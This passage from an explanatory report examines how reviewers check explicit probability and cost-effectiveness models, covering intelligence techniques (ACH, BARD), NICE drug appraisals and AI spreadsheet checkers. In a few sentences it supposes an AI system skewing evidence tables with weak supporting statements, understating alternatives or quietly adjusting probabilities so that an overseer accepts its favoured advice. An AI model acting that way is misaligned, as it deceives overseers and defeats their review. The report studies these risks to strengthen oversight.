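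The formula is still useful because an overseer can start with an acceptable level of risk and work backward to the probabilities it requires. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Since the feared disasters would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They argued that nobody had justified such a low figure.

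The correction matters less for ordinary probabilities. In the recall example, suppose the manager would fall back on the 10% base probability if the system's model turned out to be flawed. The advice to recall then holds unless there is more than a 23% chance that the model is flawed:

0.75 × 0.77 + 0.10 × 0.23 ≈ 0.60

A small chance of a flaw in the argument can overturn a claim that something almost never happens, but only a large chance would overturn the recall advice. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to courts and quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. A judge given a figure like that has much more reason to examine the argument than the number.

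### Making room for what is missing

Every tree in the car experiments had an explicit "other" branch, which is the simplest remedy, and people still put far too little probability in it. An organisation could instead set that branch's probability from past cases. If one in five past failures came from causes that the models of the time didn't list, and the listed causes in a new model add up to an 8% chance of failure, the total should be about 10%. This works only if the organisation keeps its old models and records what went wrong, and the share of failures from unlisted causes may change with a new product.

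Another remedy is to have people build separate models without seeing one another's work. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance that they share an error, the chance that both are flawed is at least one in 10,000. Two recall models written by the same AI system would probably share many assumptions, and so might models built by two analysts who start from that system's list of causes.

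A chain of fallback arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one fails, can also reduce the dependence on any one assumption. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using such a chain. The first argument was that any tiny black holes the collider produced would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

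Ord and colleagues also recommend dividing the experts into a team that estimates the risk and a team that tries to demonstrate it, but they don't report a test of whether such teams find more omissions. The evidence for outside review is somewhat better. The Lewis group found serious faults in the Reactor Safety Study, though the work took seven specialists about a year. The specialists disagreed about how much risk might come from accidents that nobody had identified. Some thought these accidents would add at most a small multiple of the study's estimate. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish. The group concluded that no fault tree can be complete, and that analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that whatever they left out contributes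 little to the risk.

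## Intelligence analysts given structured methods

The Lewis group looked for faults in a model that other people had already finished. Intelligence agencies try to prevent faults earlier by training analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are prescribed procedures for setting out hypotheses and evidence. Researchers have tested a few of these techniques in controlled trials, which provide some direct evidence on whether people judge probabilities better when they have to write out their reasoning.

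### Why agencies adopted the techniques

For years, these techniques were optional for analysts. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), that changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures. Part of the case for the invasion came from an informant code-named Curveball, who invented his account of working on Iraqi biological weapons. A 2004 US law made structured techniques mandatory in intelligence work, and Britain and other Western countries introduced similar reforms.

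The agencies did little testing before giving analysts structured methods. A US government handbook describes one technique as highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence. Mandel and Dhami, who had worked with agency trainers for several years, repeatedly heard that analysts had nothing to lose by using the techniques.

### How the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Richards Heuer of the CIA devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured hypothesis and to neglect the rest.

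The analyst first lists all the hypotheses and the relevant evidence, then draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. The analyst rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, working one row at a time, then removes items that don't help distinguish the hypotheses. The analyst then adds up the inconsistent ratings in each column, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks whether a different reading of a few critical items would change the ranking, reports the conclusions and lists future events that would support or undermine them.

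Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, give an example about a graffiti suspect who is either a gang member or a street artist. In their version, which follows a widely used ACH program, an inconsistency costs more points when the evidence is more reliable and relevant:

| Evidence | Reliability and relevance | Gang member | Street artist |
|---|---|---|---|
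| Background check finds it "likely" that the suspect is a street artist | Medium | −2 | 0 |
| Informant of unknown reliability says street artist | Low | −0.5 | 0 |
| Completely reliable informant says gang member | High | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | −2.5 | −4 |

ACH therefore ranks "gang member" first. It doesn't say how much more likely that is.

Bayes' rule gives a probability if the analyst puts numbers on the evidence. Suppose "likely" means 75%, so the base probability that the suspect is a gang member is 25%, or odds of 1/3. Suppose also that the first informant is right 55% of the time and the second 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 0.82, for the first informant's statement and 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, for the second's. The odds become 1/3 × 0.82 × 19, or about 5.2, which is a probability of 84%. The two methods produce the same ranking here, but they don't always.

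### Where the scores depart from Bayes' rule

In ACH, analysts score each hypothesis only on the evidence against it. Mandel and colleagues describe two hypotheses judged on five items, with ratings from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The first hypothesis is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the second 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. An analyst following ACH would favor the second because its only negative rating is −1, compared with −2 for the first, even though four of the five items strongly support the first. The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. As Mandel and colleagues point out, Popper was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. A single report seldom refutes a claim about what a particular government is doing.

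The ranking can also depend on where an analyst draws the line between "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent". Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A, for a score of −5, and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. If the first analyst rates those three items −2 each, B gets −6 and A ranks first. If the second gives two of them −2 and one −1, the hypotheses tie. If the third gives each −1, B gets −3 and ranks first.

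The omission of base probabilities is probably more serious. An analyst can enter a base probability as one more row in the table, but ACH doesn't require it, and the row can count against a hypothesis by only a few points, however unequal the probabilities are. A task Mandel and colleagues gave analysts shows the effect. A detained man belongs to one of four tribes, and the analyst knows each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features are in each tribe. The man has six of the features, such as speaking a certain language, and lacks the other six.

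If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities in the table. The ACH scores assume that the analyst keeps all 12 rows, gives −1 when 25% of a tribe would match the man on that feature and −2 when only 10% would, and counts nothing else as inconsistent:

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability if the tribes were equally large | Correct probability | ACH score |
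|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% | −7 |

The scores produce a four-way tie, although Conda is more than five times as likely as Acanda. An analyst who broke the tie by looking more closely at only the features would choose Acanda, the least likely of the four.

### Trials with analysts

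Mandel and colleagues gave this task to 50 British intelligence analysts from the same training course, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. They randomly chose half to take their ACH training first and apply the technique to the task. The other half took the training afterwards and could work however they liked, though their instructions did ask them to consider every hypothesis and explain why they rejected the losing ones. The researchers measured how far each analyst's four probabilities were from the correct ones:

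| Measure | ACH | No set technique | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 | 0 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | 100% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the features | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The ACH group was much better at recognising which features helped tell the tribes apart, probably because the technique makes people compare each item across all the hypotheses. But this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Among the analysts without ACH, those who better judged how useful the features were also made smaller errors in their probabilities, while in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this and tentatively suggest that ACH's scoring rule fails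 to use what analysts learn from the comparison.

The trial provides no evidence that ACH improves accuracy and only weak evidence that it does harm. The groups were small, everyone did a single task, and both groups did badly. Random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points, and giving each tribe 25% would have produced about 13, well below the error of either group. When nearly everyone struggles, a trial has little chance of detecting a difference between methods.

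*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written notes from the same experiment, so its results aren't independent confirmation. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps of ACH. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and ACH may have increased inconsistency and error. According to Karvetski and Mandel, the notes also showed that ACH users were less likely to use the tribes' shares of the population. Four in five untrained analysts drew up an ACH-style table unprompted, so the trial mostly compared ACH's rules with analysts' own ways of using such a table.

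### Unreliable evidence

Analysts rarely receive exact percentages, so defenders of ACH could object that the tribe task was too artificial. Karvetski and Mandel therefore tested ACH on vaguer evidence, using six graffiti cases like the one above. Their 227 participants were Canadian graduates recruited online, not analysts, and the ACH group received only a short introduction to the technique.

The cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether each participant's judgements were consistent with one another. Before seeing any case, participants stated what probability they attached to terms such as "likely" and to each grade of informant. The researchers could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what each participant's numbers implied. The cases also came in mirror-image pairs, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent participant would swap the probabilities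 too.

ACH did not help on any of these tests. People's answers to mirror-image cases differed by 22 percentage points on average with ACH and 18 without it, a difference on the border of statistical significance. In both groups, the probabilities for the two possibilities added up to more than 100%, and people drew much weaker conclusions than their own numbers justified. Even after the researchers scaled each pair of probabilities to add up to 100%, people's answers were only 13 points from an even chance on average. Applying Bayes' rule to their own numbers would have put the answers 33 points away.

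ACH users also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. A statement from an informant who is right only half the time does not help an analyst decide which hypothesis is true, but participants tended to mark it as more consistent with the hypothesis it mentioned. On average, such a statement shifted the scores about a third as much as one that was certain to be true. An AI system could exploit this by filling a table with statements that mention the favoured answer but barely support it.

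Double counting may be an even bigger problem. Karvetski and Mandel report that in another experiment, conducted with Irwin, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. Unlike AuditForecast, ACH has no step for merging items that share a cause, and its table, with one row per item, may encourage people to treat each row as separate evidence.

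### How common is the bias that ACH is meant to cure?

Analysts may be less prone to confirmation bias than Heuer assumed. In one study, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets chose between hypotheses in a set of test cases. Judging by their choices, 66% weighed both supporting and opposing evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on opposing evidence, as Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both kinds of evidence changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only a third of those who relied on opposing evidence did.

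The layout of the table may also matter. In an experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence if the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns. The usual ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns, showed no such benefit. Rows may help because people can read everything about one hypothesis in a single line. An organisation that requires AI systems to submit evidence tables could easily test both layouts.

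Earlier trials of ACH also give it little support. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment by Lehner and others in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among non-analysts but not among analysts, though the experiment had only 24 participants across four conditions. Karvetski and Mandel cite work by Whitesmith, who found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

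### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues did find a way to make the 50 analysts' judgements more accurate without further work from the analysts. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 120%, which is impossible because the man belongs to exactly one tribe. The smallest change that fixes this is to take the same amount from each figure:

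- excess: 120% − 100% = 20%
- reduction for each tribe: 20% ÷ 4 = 5%
- adjusted probabilities: 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%

If this made a figure negative, the calculation would set it to zero and spread the remaining reduction over the others. The "smallest" adjustment is the one with the lowest sum of squared changes. It always brings an incoherent set of figures closer to the correct ones, as measured by the sum of squared gaps, because the correct ones also add up to 100%. In this example, that sum falls from about 0.041 to 0.031. The average unsquared gap happens to stay at 8.5 percentage points, so an adjustment can make the figures consistent without making them noticeably more useful.

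Across the 50 analysts, adjustment reduced the average error from 23 to 15 percentage points. It also removed most of the difference between the ACH group and the others, which suggests that the groups differed mainly because ACH users inflated their numbers more. A simpler adjustment, dividing each figure by the total, reduced the error to 13 points.

Averaging different analysts' adjusted figures reduced the error further. Suppose a second analyst's adjusted figures are 5%, 15%, 55% and 25%. The first analyst gave Conda too low a probability and the second too high, so their average is 45%, close to the correct 46%. When Mandel and colleagues averaged the adjusted judgements of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61% below its original level. Averaging just three analysts gave most of the benefit. Giving more weight to analysts whose original figures were more coherent did slightly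 worse than a plain average.

Even after adjustment, a typical analyst's judgements were no better than giving every tribe 25%. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by a similar amount, because random errors cancel and the average moves toward 25%. However, averaging made the ranking of the tribes more accurate only for the analysts' judgements, so the analysts did have some real information that was obscured in their individual answers.

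Mandel and colleagues also cite Stastny and Lehner (2018), who found that forecasts from a classified prediction market, which combined many working analysts' estimates, were substantially more accurate than forecasts on the same questions from ordinary analysis. An organisation could average an AI system's estimates over several runs, but errors common to all the runs would remain. The overseer would also get a better estimate without learning why any of the original estimates were wrong.

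### Groups that build probability models

An ACH table isn't an explicit probability model, so ACH's poor results don't show that such models fail. Training in probability reasoning has done better. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which analysts judged the probabilities of two alternatives in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53% always chose the alternative they had rated more probable, but this rose to 83% after brief training in Bayesian reasoning.

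BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi) goes further by having people build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each item has a table of probabilities. A program uses the diagram to calculate how a new piece of evidence changes every probability in it. *BARD* (Nicholson and Korb, 2020) reports that earlier software of this kind required substantial training, gave little guidance on how to build a model and did not support group work.

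*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates such a network with a late journey. Heavy traffic has a 40% chance of occurring and causes a delay 90% of the time. Rain has an 80% chance and causes a delay 60% of the time. The two are independent, and nothing else causes delays. Learning that the traveller was late raises the probability of heavy traffic from 40% to 57%. Then learning that it rained lowers that probability to 52%, because the rain may explain the delay. People often fail to make this second adjustment. It is also hard to represent in a list of separate likelihood ratios, because the importance of the rain depends on whether the traveller was late.

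BARD guides users through choosing the variables, drawing arrows between them, entering the probabilities, testing the network and writing a report. At each step, users must do their own work before they can see the rest of their group's. They contribute anonymously, so that senior or forceful members have less influence. These features come from the Delphi method, a way of collecting expert opinions in which people revise their answers after seeing other people's. A facilitator can combine the group's work into one model.

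Cruz and colleagues tested a version of BARD without the group features on 59 members of the public. Participants spent two days on three problems involving unreliable sources and overlapping evidence. Those with BARD earned 48% of the available marks, compared with 32% for those who had a blank document and general advice on reasoning. The difference is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the comparison group's marks. On the questions that asked for probabilities, the scores were 48% and 20%. However, the BARD group had 3.5 hours of training, while the others had 1.5.

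Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the whole system over five weeks. They randomly divided 256 people into 25 teams with BARD and 58 individuals who worked alone with ordinary office software. The individuals also learned pen-and-paper methods that were sufficient to solve the problems. These were the average marks:

| Problem | BARD teams | Individuals | Difference, in standard deviations of individuals' marks |
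|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 7.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Software error with two possible causes | 18.3 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack with overlapping evidence | 10.4 | 5.2 | 1.4 |

These differences are very large, but the comparison favoured BARD. Each team had about five active members a week, and the trial had no teams without BARD, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the networks and how much from working together. Cruz and colleagues' results with individuals suggest that the networks helped even without teamwork.

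Other limits of the trial matter more for an overseer. The problems stated all the necessary probabilities, so participants didn't have to decide whether a likelihood ratio should be 2 or 3. The participants weren't analysts, and about half of them dropped out. BARD's developers ran the trial themselves and chose problems they considered ideal for Bayesian networks. The US intelligence research agency that funded the work had planned an independent trial but stopped it early because too many volunteers left.

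The same agency funded TRACE, a more flexible tool that lets people work in their own order and use evidence both for and against a hypothesis. In an online experiment, its users reasoned better than people who followed a fixed sequence of steps or worked unaided. ACH's rigid rules may therefore be part of its problem, and an organisation could probably require an AI system to show its evidence and calculation without prescribing every step.

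### Building a model and checking one

Defenders of structured techniques reply that accuracy is the wrong test. In a 2009 lecture, Heuer argued that researchers should judge techniques by the quality of the analysis, because it is hard to say whether a single probability was accurate. He also recommended ACH tables to help colleagues find exactly where they disagree. On this view, a technique that doesn't improve the first draft could still be worthwhile if it helps a reviewer correct that draft.

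The graffiti case shows how much this depends on the technique. A reviewer who doubts that the "completely reliable" informant is right 95% of the time can change that number in the probability model. At 80%, the probability that the suspect is a gang member falls from 84% to 52%, and below about 79% "street artist" becomes more likely. The participants' average estimate for such an informant was 83%, so the conclusion is fragile. In the ACH table, lowering the informant's reliability from high to medium changes the score for "street artist" from −4 to −3. "Gang member" still ranks first with −2.5, and the table doesn't show how close the case has become.

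None of these trials tested whether reviewers find more faults in a structured analysis. The ACH trials measured the judgements of the people who filled in the tables. In the BARD trials, markers read the finished reports with the correct answers in front of them. Cruz and colleagues had two markers score each report, and the markers agreed more closely about reports from BARD users (a reliability of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the other reports). The BARD reports may have been easier to assess, but their quality also varied more, which tends to raise this measure.

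An experiment by Bolger and others, which Korb and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing review. People first chose the variables and arrows for a network, then saw several alternatives that supposedly came from their teammates. They rated the alternatives and revised their own networks. Both the revised networks and the ones they rated highest were substantially better than their first attempts, so people could often recognise a better model. But they had already worked on the problem and had alternatives to compare. An overseer who receives a single network from an AI system has neither advantage unless the organisation provides it. The experiment also left out the probabilities, and a biased system could make many small adjustments to them.

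Outlining an argument does not reliably help people evaluate it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, participants evaluated two articles of about 2,000 words. Some used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's method, which separates a claim from its evidence and from the principle that connects them. The method helped with only one article. People found it hard to apply, and their outlines of the same article varied greatly. An AI system could supply the outline, but a reviewer would have to check whether the outline represented the argument fairly.

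If an AI system builds the probability model, the overseer also misses much of what seems to have helped BARD's users, who had to think about which causes mattered, ask how the evidence overlapped and enter every base probability. A safety manager who only reads the finished recall model does none of this. Besides listing the expected causes in advance, the manager could sketch a simple network of them. BARD's users learned to build networks from about two hours of online lessons, so the training doesn't have to be long, though 29% of those assigned to BARD teams dropped out before finishing it.

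BARD also includes a simple program that explains a network in words, which might help a reader who did not build it. Korb and colleagues did not measure its contribution and thought it had little effect on the reports. Current language models could write much better explanations, but fluent explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers, as the fact-checking experiments showed. To find out whether such explanations help, researchers would have to give reviewers the same flawed analysis as prose, as a table and as a working network, and count the faults they find and the sound steps they wrongly reject.

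## Drug companies that must submit a working model

For more than twenty years, England's health service has relied on reviewers to check explicit models built by drug companies. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether the service should fund new medicines, and a company that wants funding normally has to submit a cost-effectiveness model with its evidence. The model is usually a large spreadsheet that calculates what the medicine would cost and how much it would improve patients' health. Like an AI adviser, the company knows more about its case than the people who judge it, and the company also stands to gain if they approve the medicine.

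### From submission to decision

According to NICE's *Guide to the processes of technology appraisal* (2018), the company supplies the main evidence and an academic group independent of NICE reviews it. The group examines the model, reruns it with other inputs and writes a report for a committee. Unless the committee is satisfied straight away, NICE publishes a draft decision, and the company can respond with new analyses or a lower price before NICE makes its final decision.

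Health benefits are measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long patients live with how well they live. One year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year at half of full quality counts as half. Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007), in *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, give the ratio that committees look at:

cost per QALY gained = (cost of new product − cost of existing treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new product − QALYs with existing treatment)

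Since April 2026, NICE's standard range for good value has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY (NICE, 2026), up from £20,000 to £30,000. The range is only a guide, and NICE accepts far higher figures for treatments of very rare diseases.

Suppose a new drug costs £40,000 per patient and the existing treatment £10,000. The company estimates that patients get 3 QALYs with the new drug and 2 with the existing treatment. The reviewers find a better study of the existing treatment, which suggests 2.25:

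- company's version: (£40,000 − £10,000) ÷ (3 − 2) = £30,000 per QALY
- reviewers' version: (£40,000 − £10,000) ÷ (3 − 2.25) = £40,000 per QALY

The reviewers raised one input by an eighth, which raised the drug's cost per QALY by a third and moved it from inside the range to above it. The effect was this large because the ratio depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. The break-even point is about 2.14 QALYs for the existing treatment, so the committee knows which figure to debate.

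### Slips in submitted models

*Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) examined all 41 single-product appraisals that NICE completed in 2017. Only two had no reported technical errors. Nineteen had between one and four, sixteen had between five and nine, and four had more than ten. Transcription errors, such as copying a number wrongly, made up 29% of the total, logic errors another 29% and computational errors 25%. Every model had already gone through at least one kind of validation.

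The errors don't seem to have changed the outcome of many appraisals. NICE mentioned them in its final document for eight of the 41 appraisals, and it recommended all eight products. But NICE can recommend a product for other reasons, such as a lower price, so this doesn't show that the errors were small.

An earlier audit, *Technical Errors in Cost-Effectiveness Models* (Trueman and Livings, 2013), found technical errors less often, in 39 of the 102 appraisals it searched (38%). It counted only errors that reviewers had identified and that had come up at committee level, which probably explains much of the difference. Trueman and Livings also had trouble working out how much the errors had changed the results, because the corrected models often included other changes. To find out how much errors matter, an organisation should have its reviewers correct them and record the new result before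 changing any assumptions.

### How many planted errors people find

Audits of real models can count only the errors that somebody noticed. To measure how many errors people miss, researchers plant some in a spreadsheet and ask people to find them. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of them. They then met in groups of three and found 83%.

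The groups found no errors that their members had not already found individually, and one group left out an error its members had already found. If members had missed errors independently, three people who each find 63% of the errors would together find 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups found less than that, which suggests that some errors were hard for everybody to find, so adding more reviewers of the same kind has limited value.

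*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people. Detection rates vary widely between errors. In a study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest ones, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors.

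*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that people find close to 90% of errors only when these are typing or pointing mistakes in short formulas. They do far worse with faulty logic and with omissions, which were also the hardest faults to notice in the fault trees.

Even careful builders make enough mistakes that a large model will probably contain at least one. In experiments, people get roughly 1% to 5% of cells wrong. If the rate is 1% and the final result depends on 100 cells, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Panko also lists inspections of 85 working spreadsheets. Each inspection took several days, and 94% of the spreadsheets had errors, almost the same share as Radeva and colleagues found in the NICE models.

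People who build spreadsheets rarely suspect that they have made errors. In one experiment, students who had just built one gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that it contained an error, but 86% of them had made at least one. A company's assurance that it has checked its own model is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct. The recall model would be easier to check than a drug company's model because it has only four inputs and a few lines of arithmetic. But an AI system that recommends something complicated could submit a model with thousands of cells, and its overseer would face the same difficulty as NICE's reviewers.

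### Assumptions that favour the product

The reviewers spend more of their effort on choices that are not clearly wrong. Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus (2017), in *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses*, studied 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In 93 of them, the reviewers reran the company's model at least once with something changed. The table shows what kinds of change those 93 reports contained, with one example of each:

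| What the reviewers did | Share of reports | Example | Effect on cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed a definite error | 35% | Arithmetic error in the share of patients given certain later drugs | £33,732 to £33,817 |
| Corrected a breach of NICE's rules or good practice | 18% | Wrong method of discounting future costs and benefits | Up by £370 |
| Tried a different judgement | 89% | Same quality of life for two groups of patients in remission | Up by about 11% |
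| Produced their own preferred version | 48% | Several changes combined | £33,732 to £47,239 |

The first and last examples come from the same appraisal of the cancer drug pemetrexed. Correcting the arithmetic added £85 to the cost per QALY, while all the reviewers' changes together added £13,507. Carroll and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, not averages, and called for a proper study of how much definite errors change results.

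*Problems with the interpretation of pharmacoeconomic analyses* (Hill, Mitchell and Henry, 2000) reviewed 326 submissions that drug companies made to Australia's medicine subsidy scheme between 1994 and 1997. It found serious problems in 218 of them, or 67%. Of the 249 problems, 154 concerned how well the drug worked compared with its alternatives, and 71 concerned the modelling, including clinical assumptions and costs. Fifteen were disagreements about which alternative to compare the drug with, and only nine were serious calculation errors.

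In NICE's early appraisals, a university group often built its own model of the product that the company had modelled. *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness* (Miners, Garau and Fidan, 2005) compared the two models' results in 27 appraisals to look for bias. The company's cost per QALY was lower in 21, the same in two and higher in four. If companies and academics had disagreed only at random, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times. The companies' interest in a low figure is the more obvious explanation, though the academics may have been too cautious.

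Chauhan and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference in 32 appraisals. Companies tended to give lower costs for their own product and lower health benefits for the existing treatment. There was no significant difference in the benefits they claimed for their own product or in the costs they gave for the existing treatment. A reviewer who looked only for exaggerated claims about the new drug would have missed one of the two main sources of the gap. An AI system that favoured a recall might similarly understate how well a repair programme would work, while describing the recall quite accurately.

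The researchers had hoped to trace the gap to particular inputs, such as drug prices, but gave up because the two models in each appraisal were structured so differently and the submissions often explained their methods poorly. Although both sides had written out a full calculation, specialists couldn't work out exactly why the answers differed.

### How often the review changes the decision

Committees often reject the company's cost per QALY at the draft stage. In the appraisals that Carroll and colleagues studied, NICE published a draft for 81 products. The companies had claimed a figure below £20,000 for 33 of these products, and the committees agreed for only nine.

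Carroll and colleagues found that the reviewers' reruns clearly influenced the recommendation in 72% of the drafts and 47% of the final decisions they could assess. They counted a rerun as an influence when the document cited it in explaining the recommendation, which doesn't prove that the committee would have decided differently without it. The share was lower for final decisions partly because the companies had done new work that replaced the analyses the reviewers originally criticised.

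Only 14 of the 81 drafts were favourable, but NICE eventually recommended 53 of the products, sometimes for a limited group of patients. The companies had since supplied further analyses and, in 23 cases, offered a discount. The recommendation improved in 15 of those 23 cases. So a refusal often led to better evidence or a lower price rather than permanent rejection. NICE now recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates.

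A committee can sometimes approve a drug without settling which assumptions are right. The maker of rivaroxaban, a drug to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, claimed it cost £18,883 per QALY. The reviewers ran 21 analyses comparing it with the standard drug, with results as high as £62,568. After more work, the committee concluded that the true figure was between £2,870 and £29,500. The top of that range is about ten times the bottom, but all of it was low enough for approval.

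### AI systems that check models

Checking these models takes so long that researchers have begun to give parts of the work to AI systems. Evidence on this use of AI is still limited. *Systematic literature review of the use of generative AI* reports that over 90% of the studies it covered were conference abstracts from commercial authors, and so are most of the newer studies described here.

*Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?* (Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to run 13 tests from NICE's own checklist on a NICE model of asthma treatments. Each test changes an input and checks that the result responds as it should. For example, if every year of life has a quality of zero, the model should produce zero QALYs. The asthma model passed 12 tests and failed one because a user had not fully updated a table of default values. It passed that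 test once somebody corrected the table. The asthma model had already been through NICE's usual checks and the researchers planted no errors in it, so the result doesn't show what share of errors this method would catch.

Several studies from November 2026 did plant errors. Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues, in *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent?*, put 40 errors into two models with more than 100,000 cells each. They compared their company's AI agent with an ordinary language model that couldn't recalculate the spreadsheet, and with two senior health economists who had five hours. In *Why Are HTA Reviewers Still Hunting for Coding Errors?*, the same company tested its agent on a simulated company submission. Pandey, Kaur and Singh, in *Automated Technical Verification of Health Economic Models Using a Generative-AI Agent*, tested another agent on 25 models. Ribes, Szende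 and colleagues, in *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a cancer model, using plain prompts and no special tools.

| Study and checker | Planted errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, own agent | 38 of 40 | 15% of flags |
| Srivastava and colleagues, two economists | 22 of 40 | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues, ordinary language model | 18 of 40 | 69% of flags |
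| Srivastava and colleagues, own agent on simulated submission | 39 of 40 | 6% of flags |
| Pandey and colleagues, agent | 88% of 120 | 6% false-positive rate |
| Ribes and colleagues, one error at a time | 58 of 72 | – |
| Ribes and colleagues, all errors at once | 33 of 72 | 7 flags |

The false alarms matter as much as the detection rates. If each error it found accounts for one correct flag, the ordinary language model raised about 58 flags, 40 of them wrong. The specialised agent raised about 45, seven of them wrong. Someone who doesn't know the subject would struggle to tell the correct flags from the wrong ones in either list.

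Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the economists' result depends heavily on the time limit. In their earlier test, reported in *AI Agent for Automated Quality Check of MS Excel Based Cost-Effectiveness Models*, human reviewers found 80% of the planted errors and took more than ten times as long as the agent, which needed up to two hours per model. The planted errors differed between the two tests, so the comparison is only rough.

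The errors that the AI checkers missed are more informative than the totals. The 14 that Claude Opus 4.8 missed when errors were tested one at a time were all valid formulas that gave believable numbers, and nobody could have recognised them as wrong without comparing them with an outside source. The agent that Pandey and colleagues tested most often missed errors that required judgement about the model's structure, such as an unsuitable method of predicting survival beyond the end of a trial. These errors resemble the favourable assumptions that human reviewers spend most of their time on.

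AI checkers could still help with those assumptions indirectly, by leaving people more time to examine them. Slips are worth catching quickly, since a double count planted in a model in *An Agentic AI Model Validator for Automated Quality Check* overstated a drug's five-year cost by about £8.4 million, or 14%. Companies can use the same tools before they submit. *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, by Verhoek, Serip and Zhang of the drug maker AstraZeneca, reports that an agent built on Claude found every major and moderate problem that human reviewers had found in four industry models. But a company could also use a checker to learn which favourable assumptions the checker fails to flag.

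### AI systems that build models

AI systems can already do much of the clerical work of modelling. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Automate the Adaptation of Excel Health Economic Models*, Rawlinson, Teitsson and colleagues used an AI system to adapt three models to a new setting, and it entered 512 of 514 values correctly.

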